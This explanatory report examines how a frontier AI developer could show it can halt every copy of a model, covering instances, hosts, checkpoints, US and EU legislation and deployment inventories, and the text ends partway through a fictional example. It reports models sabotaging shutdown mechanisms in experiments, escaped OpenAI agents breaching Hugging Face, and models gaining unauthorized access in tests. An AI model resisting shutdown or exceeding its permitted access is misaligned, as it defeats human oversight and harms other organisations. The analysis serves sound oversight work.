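# What evidence a frontier AI developer can give that it could halt all copies of its model

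## What counts as a copy of a model, and what halting one involves

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A regulator, a court or a large customer may want to know whether a developer could stop one of its models everywhere it runs. This became a practical question on June 12, 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez (2026) opens *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how institutions halt dangerous systems, with this episode. He argues that the popular phrase "kill switch" is misleading because it suggests one button, while an AI system can be interrupted at several points that different parties control.

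### From a file to a service

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, a program repeatedly shows the model text, measures how wrong its predictions are, and adjusts the weights slightly. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a consumer hard drive. Anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model. The file can be duplicated like any other, and nothing in it sends information back to the company that made it. Any stored set of the weights is a copy, whether or not anyone is running it.

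A copy stored on a disk produces no output. To use it, an operator loads the weights into the memory of specialised chips. A serving program then feeds in a user's text and computes the reply a word or part of a word at a time. Running a trained model this way is called inference, and a copy that is loaded on chips and producing output is called an instance.

The largest models do not fit on one chip. *Tackling the Data-Parallel Load Balancing Bottleneck in LLM Serving* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which operators split the weights across a group of chips that together make one instance, then load the same weights onto more groups. A large system has tens to hundreds of these groups. Once a request is assigned to a group, it stays there until the reply is complete, because moving it would mean moving the large working memory that builds up as the model generates the reply. If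 an operator tries to halt the model by turning away new requests, those already running will still finish unless someone stops them.

Users send their text to a single address under a single model name, and a program called a load balancer picks the instance that handles it. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) presents a full year of records from one hosting platform, ending in April 2026. The platform handled 6.1 billion requests for 9,174 models that year on 875,921 serving instances, which did not all exist at once. For one popular DeepSeek model, the number of active instances fell over two months as the volume of text fell. At busy times the load balancer also spread a single user's requests across many instances. A count of instances is therefore accurate only for a stated moment, and a tester who gets an error from the public address learns very little about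 the instances behind it.

### Where the copies sit

The easiest copies to stop are those the developer runs itself behind a first-party service, meaning its own app or application programming interface (API). The developer's engineers can unload these copies directly.

Many customers reach the same model through a partner host, a cloud company that operates instances and sells access to them. The developer has to ask the host to halt these instances. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that the company that trains a model is generally not the one that serves it, and that a company that serves models can lie about which model it is running. Customer-run deployments are on systems that the customer controls and the developer cannot enter, such as a closed government network. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for overseeing inference and judged none adequate against an operator with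 the resources of a state.

Copies inside the developer are easy to overlook because nobody outside pays for them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering work at the company at any one time in August 2026. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as an AI system that uses tools and acts on its environment in pursuit of goals, with little or no human oversight. Many agents can share one instance, so an outsider cannot work out the number of instances from this figure. Developers publish such figures voluntarily, each by its own measure. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* also quotes an assessment that internal agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments. If so, a company's list of instances based on approved uses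 could miss some.

Internal copies can also be missed because of how "internal deployment" is defined. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) counts a model as internally deployed if it does privileged tasks such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the company's infrastructure, even if the public can also buy access to it. The paper rejects a narrower definition, used by some writers, that covers only models available to nobody outside the developer. The paper's definition is better for the purpose of halting, because under the narrower one a developer could withdraw a public model, report that it had no internal deployment of that model, and still have thousands of agents running on it.

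Training runs also contain copies. The training program saves the weights at intervals so that a crash does not waste weeks of computing, and each saved set, or checkpoint, is a copy of the model at that stage. Late checkpoints may be nearly as capable as the finished model. Reinforcement learning runs also involve inference, with instances of the model producing answers and a scoring program rewarding the good ones.

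Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, are a borderline case. One definition quoted in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) counts a model as internal even when the company gives "a few external experts" access. Evaluators who work through the developer's own interface hold no copy, but if any received the weights, halting all copies would involve asking for those weights back.

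A developer cannot halt copies made from weights it has published for anyone to download (an open-weight release) or from weights someone has stolen, perhaps without its knowledge. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, consider it relatively straightforward to shut down an AI system confined to data centers, but are unsure whether it is technically possible to shut down one that has spread across personal computers.

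Derivatives are models that someone has made by further training or altering the original weights. The records of Nixon and colleagues included 5,252 private models that individual users had deployed, some of them fine-tuned variants. A derivative is a separate file, often with a new name, and if it has a new name, a search for the original one will not find it.

### Five acts that people call shutdown

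Halting a model means ensuring that no instance within a stated scope produces output. People use "shutdown" to mean this and at least four other things.

The quickest method is to refuse requests, also called access revocation. The developer changes a setting in the software that passes requests to the model, and users get an error message. The instances can stay loaded, but with no requests coming in, they fall idle once they finish their last replies. Refusal can therefore amount to a halt for traffic that passes through that software, as long as the setting stays in place. It doesn't stop requests that reach the model another way.

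Stopping instances goes further. The operator ends the serving program and clears the weights from the chips, and must also turn off the software that automatically replaces failed instances, or new ones will appear. None of this should depend on the model's cooperation. Perez reviews experiments in which Schlatter and colleagues told models to allow a shutdown, and some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs so that they could finish a task. Most models were more likely to resist when the instruction was moved into the system prompt, which holds standing instructions that take priority over a user's message. These set-ups were contrived, and in a benchmark of more realistic situations the rate was about 16 percent. Perez still draws the sound practical lesson that a model's output has no effect until an ordinary program executes it, and engineers can stop that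 program by revoking a password or cutting a connection, whatever the model writes.

Stopping training is a separate decision, usually made by different staff and carried out on different machines. OpenAI's handling of Astra, a model still in development at the time, shows how loosely companies can use the word "pause". According to Perez, OpenAI reported in August 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. It paused the internal activities that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments, but continued developing it.

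Deleting every copy of the weights is the only one of these acts that a developer cannot reverse. Companies have reasons to keep the weights. Anthropic has committed to preserving those of every model it has publicly released for at least the lifetime of the company, so that it can make old models available again. It retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, and under that commitment the model's weights still exist. The forum post *On model weight preservation* objects that this could be reckless in a real emergency, since an outsider might steal the stored weights or an AI system might smuggle them out. A milder proposal in the same discussion is to keep dangerous weights offline and isolated, as laboratories keep smallpox. A developer needs separate evidence for a halt and for a deletion, and deletion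 is harder to prove.

The last act in halting a model is to end what an agent has already started elsewhere. An agent consists of a model and a program that carries out the model's instructions, and the two usually run on different firms' servers. After the developer stops the model, the program can still carry out instructions it has already received. The customer can stop the program, but the model will keep serving everyone else. Perez lists six places where someone could interrupt such a system, from the model's output to the power supply, but none of these interruptions would take back a message, reverse a payment or restore a changed record. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that had escaped a test environment compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI could have switched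 the agents off, but it did not trace them to its own test until four days later.

In a hypothetical case, a developer announces at noon that it has shut down a model. Its API now answers every request with an error, but that is only one of the five acts. The model's instances are still loaded, and the developer's researchers and their agents continue to use them through an internal address. At one o'clock, a training run that started from the same weights saves another checkpoint. The original weights are still stored in three data centers. At a customer's office, a program is issuing the ninetieth of two hundred refunds listed in the model's last reply, which it received at 11:58.

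### Ability, evidence and promises

A developer may be able to halt its model but have no evidence that it can. It may also wrongly believe that it can, because a script is out of date or a host has started instances in a region nobody recorded. Evidence of the ability is anything that would look different if the developer lacked the ability. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) similarly defines verification as processes or tools that increase one party's confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations.

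By that standard a promise is weak evidence, since a company can make one whether or not it could keep it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines one developer's commitment to pause development "when necessary" and to remove a model from the market "as a last resort", and scores it at 25 percent. The developer had not stated what would trigger either step or how it would carry them out. Many frameworks do not go that far. Perez finds that the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind make no provision for halting a model that is already running. Microsoft is more concrete in its general AI standard of 2022, where it asks development teams to describe how they would roll a system back or turn features off, and how long each takes to reach all endpoints. But a description does not show that the rollback or shutoff works, and a developer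 has little reason to test them, because it loses revenue and angers customers every time it stops a model.

A developer's claim that it can halt all copies is false if it has forgotten even one, and successfully stopping the others will not reveal the one it missed. Scher and Thiergart call monitoring every copy of a deployed model difficult because it requires knowing about all inference. One approach they call promising is to use strong security to keep the weights from leaving a data center, and to monitor that data center closely. A developer that has already sent its weights to hosts and customers cannot cover every copy this way, though it might cover some.

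What a developer can do is make a narrower claim that somebody else could catch out. "We can shut the model down" is too vague to fail. Compare: "Within thirty minutes of an order from the chief security officer, the on-call infrastructure team can stop every instance of this model that serves our own app and API; copies at partner hosts, in research and with customers are not included." An outsider could test that, because it settles four matters:

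- **Which copies.** The claim names the places it covers and the places it leaves out, and says whether it includes checkpoints and derivatives.
- **Which act.** Refusing requests, stopping instances, stopping training, deleting weights and ending agents' actions each leave different traces, so a checker has to know which traces to look for.
- **How fast.** A time limit needs a start and an end. The clock might start with the order or with the first engineer's response, and it should stop when the last instance in scope has produced its last output, which can be well after users begin to see errors.
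- **Who carries it out.** This means a named role with the passwords and the authority to act, at three in the morning as well as at noon. Where a partner host or a customer would have to do the work, the claim has to name that party, since the developer's own engineers cannot demonstrate a stop on machines they do not run.

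## What laws and bills ask a developer to show

A law can require a developer to be able to stop its model, to disclose whether it can, or to prove to someone else that it can. A developer that doesn't know its stop script has broken fails the first requirement but may still report in good faith that it can stop the model, and only the requirement to prove it would reveal the fault.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), usually called SB 1047. A narrower bill, SB 53, became law a year later as the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in July 2026. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets the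 European Commission seek a model's removal from the market. The table compares each text with the four parts of a checkable claim.

| Text | Which copies | Which act | How fast | Who carries it out | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Those the developer controls | Stop training and operation | "Promptly" | Developer | Ability, with a yearly outside audit |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Those the developer owns and controls | Shut down | "Promptly", with a published timeline | Developer | Disclosure |
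| SB 53 as enacted | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Developer | Disclosure of incident response in general |
| AI Kill Switch Act (in committee) | Systems a company operates and offers to others | Stop inference, end or suspend access, shut down | "As soon as practicable" after an order | Operator | Ability, with proof only after an order |
| EU AI Act | Models on the EU market | Restrict, withdraw or recall | No fixed limit | Provider | Compliance with a request |

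### SB 1047 and the word "controlled"

SB 1047 applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". The bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the model's training, the model itself where the developer controlled it, and all derivatives that the developer controlled. Derivatives included unmodified copies, lightly fine-tuned copies and copies combined with other software, so a developer could not have left a copy out by renaming it or building it into a product.

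The limit was the word "controlled", which the bill does not define. A developer clearly controls the instances behind its own API and clearly does not control weights it has published. Partner hosts are harder to classify, because the contract may entitle the developer to demand a stop on machines that the host runs. A regulator could argue that this right amounts to control, and the developer could answer that it can only ask the host to stop. Two developers with identical arrangements could therefore reasonably have reported different scopes.

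The developer also had to have the ability before the model existed. Starting that early makes sense because a training run already contains copies of the model. But the developer's evidence at that point could only have concerned the means of halting the model, such as scripts, permissions and staff, and perhaps a trial on an older model. A developer could have satisfied the duty on the first day of training and lost the ability a year later, after adding two hosts and a dozen regions.

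Other parts of SB 1047 would have required the developer to write a safety protocol describing in detail when it would carry out a full shutdown, and to review the protocol every year. The protocol would have had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed it, and senior staff would have been responsible for compliance. From 2026 the developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year and send the state's Attorney General a statement of compliance. Of the texts compared here, SB 1047 came closest to requiring evidence that a developer had a continuing ability to shut down its model, because an auditor would have had to form some view of whether the shutdown worked. But the shutdown clause didn't prescribe a test, so an auditor might have only read the procedure.

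Newsom objected in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller models might prove as dangerous. He also objected that the bill's requirements did not depend on whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

### How the shutdown clause dropped out of SB 53

SB 53 at first dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, and gained its transparency rules only in July 2025. That month its author, Senator Scott Wiener, also agreed to add a clause on shutdown, according to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July 16 hearing. The clause would have required a large developer to publish whether it could "promptly shut down copies of foundation models owned and controlled by" the company, whom it would notify in an emergency, and how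 quickly it would act. The committee left out open-weight models, reasoning that their developers no longer control them.

The committee stressed that the clause only required disclosure, so a developer could lawfully have answered "no". But the draft also banned materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so a company that published a "yes" would have had a legal reason to find out whether it was true. The same set of amendments added yearly outside audits, starting in 2030.

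The enacted text kept the ban on misleading statements but dropped the shutdown clause and the audits. In California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, in force since January 2026, the corresponding item reads in full: "Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents." A developer must describe its approach to that subject but need not mention shutdown. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second *SB 53* analysis (September 2025) lists the changes made to meet opponents' concerns, which removed the audits, simplified the disclosure requirements, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The list omits the removal of the shutdown clause, which can be seen only by comparing the July and September texts.

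The law in force still bears on halting indirectly. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and it may not make materially false statements about its compliance. If its framework included the sentence "we can stop every instance behind our own API within thirty minutes" and this were untrue, the Attorney General could pursue the company, unless it had made the claim in good faith and on reasonable grounds. This liability gives a voluntary claim more weight than an ordinary promise, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to cut the sentence.

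Incident reporting would not reliably reveal a failed halt either. SB 53 requires a developer to report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or bodily injury. The developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls, if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe. A company that tried to stop a model, missed a hundred instances and found them a week later, with nobody hurt, would ordinarily not have to report the failure.

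### The AI Kill Switch Act, clause by clause

The federal bill would amend the part of the Homeland Security Act that governs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The Secretary of Homeland Security would act through CISA's director. The bill would cover any company that operates an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing, offers that system to others through an API or hosted service, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

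These conditions apply to the company that operates a system, whether or not it trained the system. A partner host with enough revenue from a model could therefore carry the duty for its own instances, which would settle a question that SB 1047 left open. The revenue test has two gaps. Read literally, it exempts a model in its first calendar year on sale, because the model earned nothing the year before. It would also exempt a model that a developer uses only for its own research. The Secretary would have to update the definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, and could close the first gap that way.

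Within the same 90 days the Secretary would have to issue rules requiring each company to maintain the technical capability to do four things:

- stop inference;
- end users' access;
- suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use;
- shut the system down.

The list usefully separates refusing requests from stopping instances. It does not define "shut down", which presumably means more than stopping inference, since the two are separate items. It leaves out stopping training, which SB 1047 included, and ending what agents have already started. CISA would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting down a system, so the standards could come up to three months after the binding rules were due.

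The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, matched to the severity of the risk. A company might slow the model's output, restrict users or computing power, disable one capability, suspend the system, or move the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. With that last option, a lawful shutdown could leave an older version of the same model running, so anyone checking the halt would have to know which versions the order covered. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, lists throttling among the abilities that developers would have to maintain, but the bill only obliges the Secretary to consider requiring it.

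The government's emergency power depends on a "covered incident". The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

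The Secretary may order any of the four actions above, in proportion to the danger, after determining that such an incident has occurred and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company must then, as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and the system's telemetry (its automatic activity records), notify operators and users as far as it can, and confirm to the Secretary that it has carried out the order. It therefore cannot comply by deleting the weights, which investigators may need to learn what went wrong.

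The bill requires the Secretary to verify the company's attestation of compliance through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. No other text compared here obliges a government to check for itself that a model has stopped. But this check comes after an order. Until an incident occurs, the Secretary may subpoena documents and open investigations, and so could ask for evidence that the company is able to halt its model, but is not required to, so a company could go for years without showing anyone that it can.

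The bill sets penalties of up to $2 million for each day of a violation, and up to $20 million a day for violating its emergency provisions. At the higher rate, a company would owe $500 million, the bill's revenue threshold, after 25 days. But under a later clause, a technical defect that leads to a violation does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A stop script that fails appears to be a technical defect, and the clause does not exclude failures during an emergency. The clause makes testing safer for companies, because a fault found in a drill brings no penalty if they repair it in time. It also protects a company that never tested. Because the bill exempts companies' nonpublic submissions from freedom-of-information laws, outsiders might never learn whether a company had tested.

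By late November 2026 the bill, now H.R. 9917, was in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, had planned to introduce his own shutdown bill in September. Senators of both parties expected none of the pending AI bills to advance, Stanciuc reported in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026).

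### What the European Commission can order

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act applies product-law measures to general-purpose AI models. The Commission may request that a provider restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. It may first open a structured dialogue with the provider. A provider that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As adopted in 2024, the Act allowed the Commission to use these enforcement powers from August 2, 2026.

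The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, the products built on models. Withdrawal prevents a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall aims to get a system back from those who deploy it, take it out of service or disable its use. Neither is the same as halting every instance of a model. For example, a provider could take a model off the European market by refusing requests from Europe, while the same instances kept answering users in Brazil and the company's own researchers.

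A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet their duties under the Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models. Signatories commit to restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model if necessary when they find its risks unacceptable. They also commit to documenting their risk management in a written framework and in a report on each model, and to keeping a registry of the devices and places where they store unreleased weights. The registry is meant to prevent theft, but it would also be useful evidence for a halt. None of these commitments requires a signatory to rehearse a halt.

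Of these texts, only SB 53 and the EU's AI Act are in force, and neither requires a developer to prove that it could halt its model. Ted Lieu's office wrote in July 2026 that developers of powerful models were not even required to maintain a working ability to intervene.

### Who should be able to order a stop

The sponsors mainly argue that AI now takes actions as well as answering questions. Lieu points to systems that carry out financial transactions, control transportation or conduct cyber operations, and argues that people must be able to stop them when they go wrong. His office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. Refineries and chemical plants offer a precedent. They have standard emergency systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous, as Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) note in *AI Kill Switches*.

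The bill would require companies to be able to stop their systems, and it would let the government order them to do so. This argument supports one of these proposals much better than the other. Most of the objections concern the government's power to give that order.

The sponsors argue that the government already has such a power but lacks rules for it. In June 2026 it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's view of that episode, which is that the United States can treat frontier AI as a national-security asset but has no coherent legal framework for when, or by what standard, to do so. Lieu's office also calls the use of export law awkward, and presents the bill as the remedy for that episode and for the July breach in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging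 Face.

The bill fits neither the June order nor the July breach well. The June order responded to what the models could do, and a dangerous ability is not by itself a covered incident, so the bill would not have authorized that order. The bill also does not repeal the export power, which a future administration could use again. Broadband Breakfast points out that a covered incident must happen outside structured testing and that covered systems are those offered to others, while the July breach began inside a test of an unreleased model. Lawyers could argue that agents loose in another company's network are no longer in a test, but they would find it harder to argue that OpenAI was already offering the model to the public.

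Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who can order a shutdown, what it covers and when it is justified. The AI Kill Switch Act is fairly clear on the first point. The Secretary of Homeland Security decides, with no court involved beforehand. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the request fails if the Secretary does not answer within five days. The order stays in force in the meantime. The company may also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order, though it may have lost customers by then.

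The other two complaints have more force. The bill doesn't define "shut down" or settle whether an order to a developer reaches instances that a partner host operates. The trigger is also loose, because a loss-of-control scenario, read literally, requires no harm. A coding agent that misreads an instruction and deletes the wrong files could qualify. The duty to act in proportion would restrain a reasonable Secretary but give a company little help against an unreasonable one during the days that matter.

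A piece in CyberScoop argues that the Act would make American systems weak by design. Its example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with guaranteed access for the government. Within a year, researchers had found a flaw that let others abuse that access. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the chip had government access built in, whereas under this bill the Secretary sends an order and the company's own staff carry it out. Developers can also already unload their models, because they need to do so in routine operations. An intruder who captured the controls for unloading models could still take down a service that hospitals or banks rely on, so the controls need strong protection with or without a law.

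Some opponents think the danger is imaginary. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) attributes the bill to science fiction scenarios. Supporters respond by pointing to incidents from that summer. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion piece that Ted Lieu's office republished, cites the Hugging Face breach and three incidents in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to outside companies during security tests. These cases show that agents get into systems their developers did not intend them to enter. They are weaker evidence that a government order would have stopped the agents sooner, since OpenAI did not know at first that the agents in the Hugging Face breach were its own.

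Others worry about competition. The Logic reports an argument from Silicon Valley that slowing American companies would help Chinese developers, who would not stop. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that Britain's government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which backs the bill, answers the competition argument by saying that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", because customers will trust agents with more important work if someone can stop them. His reply is fair as applied to the ability to halt a model, since maintaining that ability slows nobody down until someone uses it. It does not cover the emergency power, which would let the government apply the brakes too.

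In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) criticize current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to shut down a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision. They conclude that if a company did not stop an escaped system itself, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut its electricity quickly. Officials might also not find the right building, and in two recent events data centers kept running on backup power after losing their connection to the grid. The researchers think a forced shutdown would realistically have to go through the courts. If a system had to be stopped within hours, the government would therefore depend on the operator's ability to stop it, and the AI Kill Switch Act would not require the government to check that ability in advance.

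## Making an inventory of every copy

An operator can stop only the copies it knows about. A deployment inventory is a dated list of every known copy and instance of a model, including who operates each one and who can stop it. If a developer reports that it stopped all 200 deployments of a model in a drill, the number 200 comes from its inventory, so anyone judging the drill has to ask how the developer arrived at it.

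Some existing rules and proposals cover part of such a list. Signatories of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) keep a registry of unreleased weights, which would show where the files are but need not show who runs instances from them. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is broader. According to *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, the code asks both developers and system operators to keep a comprehensive inventory of their assets and how those assets depend on one another. *AI Model Registries* (2024) proposes a compulsory registry with fields such as the model's size, the computing power used to train it and the security standards that protect it. Those fields describe the model and how the developer made it, but to halt the model, a developer needs to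 know where it is running.

### What an entry holds

Each entry naturally covers one deployment, meaning one version of the model that one operator runs in one place for one purpose. A deployment may have one instance or a thousand. A stored copy that nobody runs needs an entry too, because somebody could load it. The sample below is fictional.

| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Model version and file fingerprint | Version 3.1; fingerprint begins 9f2c |
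| Operator | A partner host |
| Location | The host's data centers in Frankfurt and Dublin |
| Purpose | Paid access for the host's own customers |
| Who can stop it, and how | The host's on-call engineer, after a phone call from the developer's duty officer; the developer cannot stop it directly |
| Last check | December 1, 2026, 09:00 UTC; 14 instances, counted by the host |

The fingerprint is a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file's contents. If even one weight changes, the string changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files produce the same string. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025) criticizes developers for publishing claims about their models without any proof. A version name in an inventory also lacks proof, since anyone can type "3.1" next to any file. A checker can verify a fingerprint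 by recomputing it from the file on the operator's machine and comparing the result with the inventory.

Matching fingerprints show that two files are identical, but files with different fingerprints can still contain the same model. Operators often convert weights to a more compact number format to save memory, which changes the whole file but leaves the model nearly as capable. The inventory should therefore list the converted file under its own fingerprint and note which original it came from.

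An inventory of machines would soon be out of date, though it would be easier to make than an inventory of models. *SageServe* (2025), a study of how cloud companies serve language models, notes that a machine already set up for one model can load different weights without being fully set up again. Operators can also lease idle instances of common models to outside users and take them back when internal demand rises. A machine that served version 3.1 to the company's own staff in the morning could be serving it to outside users by the afternoon, or serving a different version.

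In the "who can stop it" field, the developer should give both the role and the method, such as a command, a phone call or a contract clause. If nobody at the developer can stop a deployment, the developer should record that. A field for what depends on the deployment would also be useful, as the UK code suggests for assets in general, because the people who rely on it will need notice or a replacement.

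### Checkpoints and derivatives

A training run can save hundreds of checkpoints, too many to enter by hand. The run can have one entry that links to the storage folder and an automatically generated list of its files. Once somebody loads a checkpoint to test it, generate training data or do research, it is a deployment and needs its own entry.

The inventory entry for each derivative also needs a field for its parent, giving the fingerprint of the file it was made from. Staff can then carry out an order to halt "this model and everything derived from it" by using these fields to find all of the model's descendants. They have to record the parent when they create the derivative, because no one can work out the link from the two fingerprints afterwards. Distilled models, which learn to imitate a larger model's output, contain none of its weights and so are not derivatives in the strict sense,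 but they may have picked up the behavior that prompted the halt. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* asks developers to state whether each internal model belongs to the same family as a public one, or is a fine-tuned or distilled variant of it. Recording the same distinction in the inventory would let whoever orders a halt decide whether to include distilled models.

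OpenAI had to find a whole family of internal research models in July 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, by July 23 staff had reported that all work involving the family was shut down, and the company had locked down the weights. On July 25 it stopped all training and inference for the main model involved and its derivatives. If all work on the family had already stopped by July 23, there should have been nothing left to stop two days later. On July 29 the company found one more checkpoint from the family, with little traffic, and shut it down too.

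OpenAI missed a checkpoint for six days, even though outside investigators and press attention gave it every reason to be thorough. During that time, on July 28, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had deactivated the research prototype behind the intrusion, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. That may well have been true of the prototype, but it was not true of the whole model family until the next day.

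### How often to renew it

*AI Model Registries* proposes that developers review their entries twice a year. That is often enough for facts about training, which rarely change, but useless for tracking running instances. *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale* (2026) describes a small commercial service whose software keeps between one and eight instances running, depending on demand. The software waits ten minutes after adding instances before it adds more, and twenty minutes after removing some. In a load test, the service grew to five instances and then shrank back to one. A large developer runs many services like this, most of them far bigger.

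New instances also start quickly. *AIBrix* (2025), which describes a system for serving language models, reports that starting one takes two to three minutes. If a developer allowed itself thirty minutes for a halt, software that replaces failed instances could in principle bring a stopped one back ten times in that period. Live counts are of limited help because they arrive late. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) cites a survey of 60 studies of automatic scaling, which found that the two main unsolved problems are still late measurements and the delay in acting on them.

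A practical inventory has two records. One is a register of deployments, which gives the minimum and maximum number of instances each deployment may have. It changes only when a person changes something, such as adding a host, opening a region or fine-tuning a new variant. The other is a timestamped count of running instances, which the serving software produces automatically every minute or so. For a team planning a halt, the maximum in the register is often more useful than the count. If three instances are running but the service may grow to eight, stopping those three will not be enough.

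A developer can also make the register hard to bypass by programming its systems to refuse to load any weights whose fingerprint has no entry. Staff would then have to register a deployment before running it. This works only on machines that the developer manages, and only if researchers have no easy way around it.

Nobody should be able to delete entries from the inventory later, either. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* points to a precedent in web security. In 2011, hackers broke into DigiNotar, a company that issued the certificates browsers use to recognize genuine websites. Engineers then created public logs of all issued certificates, which let issuers add entries but let no one remove them. A deployment inventory would have to stay confidential, but a developer could keep it in the same add-only form and give an auditor a fingerprint of it each week. If someone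 later deleted an entry, the inventory would no longer match the auditor's fingerprints.

### Checking the list against other people's records

If a developer checks its inventory only against its own deployment software, it will find only copies launched by that software. Records that other people keep for their own reasons, most commonly financial ones, are a better test.

A loaded instance occupies chips even when nobody is using it, and somebody pays for those chips. A developer can add up the chip-hours on its cloud invoices and leases, subtract those that the inventory and known training runs account for, and investigate the rest. Suppose the bills for one week cover a million chip-hours and the developer can account for 970,000. The other 30,000 would be enough to run about 179 chips all week, or 22 instances of a model that needs eight chips each. Some of those hours will be failed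 jobs and idle reserves. This method is good at finding forgotten deployments with little traffic, such as OpenAI's last checkpoint, which a search that started with the busiest services would have reached last. However, a single small instance may use too few chip-hours to be noticeable in the totals, and chips that the developer owns outright produce no invoice.

Regulators would like chip records that do not depend on the developer. Barnett and colleagues concluded that every plan they examined for halting dangerous AI needs substantial control over computing power, through tracking chips, monitoring data centers or limiting manufacturing. They also found that most of the plans rely on techniques that are still at an early stage of development. Until those techniques are ready, an outside checker will mostly have to work from invoices.

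Network logs can also help locate copies, because moving a terabyte of weights leaves a record of a large transfer, but they omit any copy that arrived before the logs begin. Partner hosts can report how many instances they run, in which regions and from which file. Where a host pays the developer a share of its sales, the payment statements provide a check on those reports. The statements omit instances that the host runs for its own staff or gives away in free trials, since these earn nothing.

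### A fictional example with 200 deployments

Suppose a developer asks two teams to list every deployment of one model running at noon on a given day. The engineering team works from its deployment software and its contracts. The finance team works from invoices, chip leases and hosts' reports, without seeing the engineers' list. Engineering finds 180 deployments and finance finds 170. Of these, 150 are on both lists, 30 are only on engineering's and 20 are only on finance's, so the developer knows of 200 in all.

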